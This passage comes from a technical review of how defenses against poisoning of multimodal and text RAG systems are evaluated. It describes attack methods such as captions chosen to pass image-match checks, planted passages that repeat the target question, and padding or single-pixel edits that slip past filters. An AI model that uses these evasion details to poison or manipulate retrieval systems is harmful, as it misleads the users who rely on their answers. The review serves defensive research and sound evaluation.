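| Liang and colleagues | 180 poisoned images in filter tests | ? | ? | ? |
| Medical attack (M3Att) | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Eletter and colleagues | 110, in 16 conditions | Altered text, image or both | ? | ? |
| *DSPrompt* | ? | 1 to 10 items | ? | ? |

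The clean scores reported for M3Att compare a model with and without retrieval, so they don't isolate the effect of a defense. None of the eight rows includes latency for slow queries.

The result for the one combined detector in the table is hard to interpret. Ha and colleagues first tested a check for improbable text and a check for image perturbations separately, with thresholds set on clean data, and neither caught any poison. They then flagged any item that failed either check, which caught the small share of poison reported earlier. The combination would have caught nothing at the original thresholds, so the thresholds must have changed, and the result doesn't show what combining the checks added.

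### Paraphrasing, a common defense with no clean baseline

Four of the eight studies tested paraphrasing, in which a language model rewords the user's question before the search so that poison written for the original wording may no longer rank highly. This adds a model call to every query and may change what the question means.

The attack in *Hidden in the Metadata* replaces an image's caption without changing the image. A language model writes several captions containing the false claim. The attacker discards those whose embeddings are too far from the image's, then picks the one closest to the target question. The results below are for MultimodalQA, a benchmark of questions about text, tables and images, with CLIP retrieving one item.

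| VLM (multimodal) | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack, paraphrased | ASR | ASR, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 44.8% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| LLaVA | 59.6% | 41.3% | 39.1% | 40.1% | 37.6% |

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy under attack in seven of the eight combinations of retriever and VLM tested on this benchmark. It never lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 4.5 points on either benchmark.

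The 3.9-point drop with BLIP-2 could mean that the reworded questions helped the poison, or that BLIP-2 answers reworded questions less well. The right image ranked first for 57.4% of the original questions and 56.5% of the reworded ones, and this small change in retrieval makes the second explanation more likely. A run with reworded questions and no poison would show which is correct, but the paper measures every drop from the clean accuracy of the original wording.

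Liu and colleagues also report no accuracy for paraphrased questions on an unpoisoned corpus, so *c*, the loss on untargeted queries, is unknown. They tested the defense with five paraphrases of each question. On InfoSeek, the paraphrases lowered the clean-label attack's success rate from 94% to 74% and raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 20%. They had almost no effect on OVEN or against dirty-label poison.

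*Hidden in the Metadata* also checks whether captions match their images. It plots the similarity scores of clean and poisoned captions, and the two distributions largely overlap. This suggests that a filter based on these scores would work poorly, but the paper sets no threshold, so it reports neither a miss rate nor a false-positive rate. The overlap is unsurprising, since the attacker chose captions that would pass such a check.

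### Same benchmark, different test

Ha and colleagues and *Hidden in the Metadata* used MultimodalQA and WebQA, with CLIP as the retriever and LLaVA as the VLM. Their results still differ without any attack or defense. The figures for Ha and colleagues are their scores under attack plus the reported drops, from runs without reranking.

| No attack, no defense (multimodal) | Ha and colleagues | *Hidden in the Metadata* |
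|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, recall with one item | 83.2% | 96.5% |
| MultimodalQA, accuracy | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| WebQA, recall with two items | 60.3% | 66.1% |
| WebQA, accuracy | 26.0% | 38.3% |

The WebQA accuracies are 12.3 points apart, about the same as the drop from purification on OVEN. Several differences in method probably contribute. Ha and colleagues dropped the questions that a VLM could answer without retrieval, while the other study kept almost all of them. Ha and colleagues' retriever compares the question only with images, while the other study's retriever also uses captions. On WebQA, one study checks whether answers contain the key entities, and the other checks whether they exactly match a standard answer. The studies also define recall differently, one as the fraction of relevant items found and the other as whether at least one was found.

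Definitions of ASR also vary. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the VLM gave the attacker's answer. *Hidden in the Metadata* counts a success whenever the VLM's answer appears in the planted caption, whether or not the retriever returned that caption. In the BLIP-2 test above, the retriever returned poison for 40.4% of questions, yet ASR was 50.0%. The two rates may use different denominators, which could explain part of the gap. But under the paper's definition, a defense that kept out every poisoned caption could still have an ASR above zero.

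### Poison that is too easy to recognise

Text defenses have a longer record of testing. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of them and argue that many report good detection because of how the evaluators built the test poison.

Most of these evaluations draw on PoisonedRAG, whose released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. Genuine documents rarely contain a user's exact question, so a filter can look excellent by finding the question, even if it cannot recognise a false claim. Differences in length can have the same effect. In one surveyed evaluation, every clean passage had exactly 100 words and the planted ones had 119 to 162, so counting words separated them almost perfectly.

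Kumar and Sahaym built two trivial detectors to show how little such results prove. One only checks whether a passage contains the question. On their general corpus, it caught all the poison and removed 2.5% of clean passages. When they deleted the question from the planted passages, it missed 88.2% of them. The other detector only counts words. It caught all the poison in the medical corpus with no false positives, because the planted passages were much shorter than the real abstracts, but it caught none in the general corpus.

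The survey sorts the 21 evaluations by how their poison was made:

| Poison used in the evaluation (text-only) | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contains the target question | 8 |
| Has an unusual length or repeats itself | 5 |
| Has neither feature | 2 |
| Undetermined from what the researchers published | 6 |

Twelve of the 21 evaluations reported no false-positive rate at their deployed threshold. Ten of those are clear omissions. The other two appear to be RobustRAG, which combines answers and doesn't classify passages, and DRS, whose paper reported only a target rate. Whether or not those two are counted, an operator can't tell from about half of the evaluations how much clean evidence the defense would delete.

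A false-positive rate measured only on attacked queries can also mislead. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of TrustRAG's first stage on PoisonedRAG's own passages. Among the top five results, it removed 99.0% of the poisoned passages and 9.5% of the clean ones. But an average of 4.79 of the five passages were poisoned, so there were very few clean ones to keep. The filter left the language model with no passages on 84 of 100 questions.

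Multimodal test poison has similar giveaways. Liu and colleagues also start each planted text with the user's question, so a filter that searched captions for the question would probably work very well on their poison. But an attacker could leave the question out. Without it, the dirty-label attack on InfoSeek would still succeed 76% of the time, down from 98%. The clean-label attack depends more on the question, and its success rate fell from 94% to 32% when the question was removed.

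Their dirty-label images are also easy to detect because all five for a question are identical files. Deleting duplicates raised accuracy under attack from 2% to 42% on InfoSeek and to 12% on OVEN. The method compares file hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, so changing one pixel in each copy would evade it. Much of the measured gain therefore comes from how the researchers copied the image. They also don't report how many clean pairs the method deleted, which could matter in a corpus where several entries share a photograph.

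Kumar and Sahaym's evidence is limited. Their preprint tests four corpora with 40 evaluation questions each. Their two measures of test poison predicted which corpora would make detection look easy, but predicted the wrong direction for 40 of 90 individual combinations of corpus, attack and defense.

Their learned scorer fails too, as the adaptive test described earlier showed. It had also learned to treat short documents as poison, so padding defeated it. After they removed document length from its inputs, it missed only 2.6% of the medical poison padded with shuffled words. A different type of model trained on the original inputs missed none of the same poison. The failure therefore reflects one model's training as much as the test data.

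They also found an error in their own version of DRS, which had set the filter's threshold using 199 clean documents, too few for 384-dimensional embeddings. DRS removed 94.5% of clean medical passages in an earlier draft and 3.5% after the correction. When a competitor publishes a defense's false-positive rate, a calibration error alone can make it wrong by that much.

### One filter, two running times

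RAGDefender takes 0.76 seconds per query on a GPU setup in the paper that introduced it, but 19 milliseconds on a desktop processor in Kumar and Sahaym's tests. That is a 40-fold difference, and one would expect the GPU setup to be faster.

The encoder explains part of this difference. The original paper used one with 1.5 billion parameters, and Kumar and Sahaym used a much smaller one. They also probably reused stored embeddings, because DRS, which also works on embeddings, took 0.4 milliseconds in the same tests, too little time to embed ten passages on an ordinary processor. Neither paper's figure seems to include the time taken to write the answer.

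Either delay, 0.76 seconds or 19 milliseconds, could be right for a particular system. If the filter can use the vectors already in the index, its delay may be closer to 19 milliseconds. If the filter needs its own encoder, the operator has to embed the results during each query or store a second set of vectors. The worked stack assumes a 2.4-second VLM call, so a 0.76-second delay would add almost a third to the generation time, while a 19-millisecond delay would add less than 1%.

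### Two results of 70% that mean different things

With Liu and colleagues' purifier, clean accuracy on OVEN was 70%. *DSPrompt*'s hardened retriever also scored 70% on InfoSeek, but in Task Fidelity (TF), which measures something different. TF is how often answers match those the same VLM gives from clean documents, and *DSPrompt* measured it on a corpus that contained poison.

TF can't be converted into accuracy without knowing which answers matched. Suppose the VLM's answers from clean documents are right 80% of the time and the defended system matches 70% of them. If every mismatch spoils a correct answer, the defended system is right 50% of the time. If the mismatches correct every wrong answer and the remaining 10% spoil correct ones, it is right 90% of the time. This range describes accuracy with poison present. The loss on clean queries could fall outside what the range implies, so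 *c* can't be calculated from TF.

### The closest thing to a common protocol

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 attacks and seven defenses in one framework. The attacks either plant a false answer or make the system refuse to answer. Each defense changes the prompt or the retrieval process, detects poison, or combines detection with such changes. GPT-4o-mini judges accuracy and attack success rate throughout, and a third metric measures retrieval. Kumar and Sahaym's survey lists the benchmark among the evaluations that report false-positive rates.

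The benchmark has five question-answering datasets and two expanded versions of each, with extra passages that support the correct answers. The expansions lowered ASR sharply without any defense. These results are for Natural Questions and its medium-sized expansion:

| Attack (text-only, no defense) | ASR, original corpus | ASR, expanded corpus |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% |
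| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 15% |
| White-box prompt injection | 97% | 14% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% |

A defense tested against black-box PoisonedRAG could lower ASR by up to 62 points on the original corpus, but by no more than 11 on the expanded one. The accuracy it regains depends on how much correct evidence the corpus already contains, so a value of *g* measured on one corpus can't be applied to another. Comparing two defenses therefore requires testing them on the same corpus and against the same attack.

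Zhang and colleagues found that detection-based defenses had a negligible effect on most attacks, even though Kumar and Sahaym list their benchmark among the eight whose poison contains the target question. These findings are compatible because the repeated question helps a detector only if the detector responds to it. A simple test for improbable wording missed all of PoisonedRAG's passages, with or without the question.

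The benchmark covers images much less. The multimodal systems it tests are vulnerable to malicious text, especially when the images and text in the corpus match poorly. But all 13 attacks only insert text, so a purifier would have no pixel perturbations to remove. The summary of its multimodal results covers the success of attacks but not the cost of defenses, and its three main metrics don't include latency or compute. Testing image defenses with the same protocol would require at least a clean-label attack, a dirty-label attack and one that changes an image's visible content.

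### How many questions does a two-point loss take?

Small samples would make defenses hard to compare even if everyone used the same protocol. In Liu and colleagues' test of merged searches, 12 of 20 answers (60%) were correct on the clean corpus, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. With 120 correct answers out of 200, the interval would be 53% to 67%.

A comparison is much more precise if both systems answer the same questions. Write *x* for the share of questions that the defense spoils and *y* for the share that it corrects. The loss is x − y, and the number of questions needed is roughly

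n ≈ 7.85 × (x + y) / (x − y)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, tell us nothing about the difference. A defense that changes many answers in both directions therefore needs a larger test.

| Two-point loss in accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Same questions, 2% spoiled and none corrected | about 400 |
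| Same questions, 4% spoiled and 2% corrected | about 1,200 |
| Same questions, 6% spoiled and 4% corrected | about 2,000 |
| Different questions, 90% correct against 88% | about 3,800 in each run |

When a VLM answers the same question differently from run to run, both *x* and *y* rise. Fixing the random seed or turning off random sampling reduces this noise. Ha and colleagues' 1,261 WebQA questions would be just enough for the second case, but most of the other multimodal tests of known size would be far too small.

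In the purification test on OVEN, accuracy fell by 12 points, a net loss of six correct answers out of 50. If the purifier spoiled six answers and corrected none, a split that one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If it spoiled seven and corrected one, the probability would be 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Readers need the result for each question to tell these cases apart.

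Showing that a defense barely reduces accuracy also takes a large test. If the defense changes 2% of answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, ruling out a two-point loss takes about 800 questions. The example in the previous section, where 1% of queries were targeted, allowed a loss of only half a point. If the share of changed answers stays the same, detecting a loss that small takes 16 times as many questions as detecting a two-point loss, or about 19,000 instead of 1,200.

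Estimating a false-positive rate requires a separate sample of clean items. A filter that removes none of 300 clean items could still have a false-positive rate of 1%, and items retrieved for the same query are less informative than independent ones. The latency of the slowest queries is even harder to estimate. With 100 timed queries, the confidence interval for the 95th percentile runs from about the 91st fastest query to the 99th, so one or two unusual delays can change it a lot. With 1,000 queries, it runs from about the 937th to the 964th.

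### A minimum report

An evaluation of a multimodal stack would let operators compare costs if it reported at least the following:

| Measurement | What to report |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Clean and poisoned runs on the same questions, with the outcome for each question |
| Combinations | Every on/off combination of the defenses, on both corpora |
| False positives | The rate at the deployed threshold on unattacked queries, and the share of queries that lose all relevant items |
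| Latency | Median and 95th percentile for a complete answer, with the hardware and the stages timed |
| Compute | One-off GPU-seconds for the corpus, and GPU-seconds, model calls and tokens per query |
| Poisoning rates | Corpus share, retrieved poison share and targeted-query share |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for each rate and each difference between systems |

Researchers choose what share of test questions the attack targets, so they should report accuracy separately for targeted and untargeted questions. Operators can then weight the two results by the share they expect in practice. Researchers should also compare filters on the same poisoned data and at the same false-positive rate. Otherwise, a filter can seem more accurate just because it deletes more.

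Reports should also describe the poison. Kumar and Sahaym recommend reporting how often planted passages contain the target question and how their lengths compare with those of clean documents. They also recommend checking that modified poison still reaches the search results. When they removed both the question and the length difference from their medical poison, the search retrieved only 18% of the planted passages, but all of those got past their scorer. The scorer's miss rate was therefore 100%, although only 18% of the planted passages got through the whole pipeline. For images, a report should also say whether the planted files are exact copies, how large the pixel changes are, and whether the attacker prepared for the defense.

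Most of this depends more on better records than on extra computation. In the earlier estimate for every combination of four defenses, the VLM calls took about half as much GPU time as purifying OVEN once.
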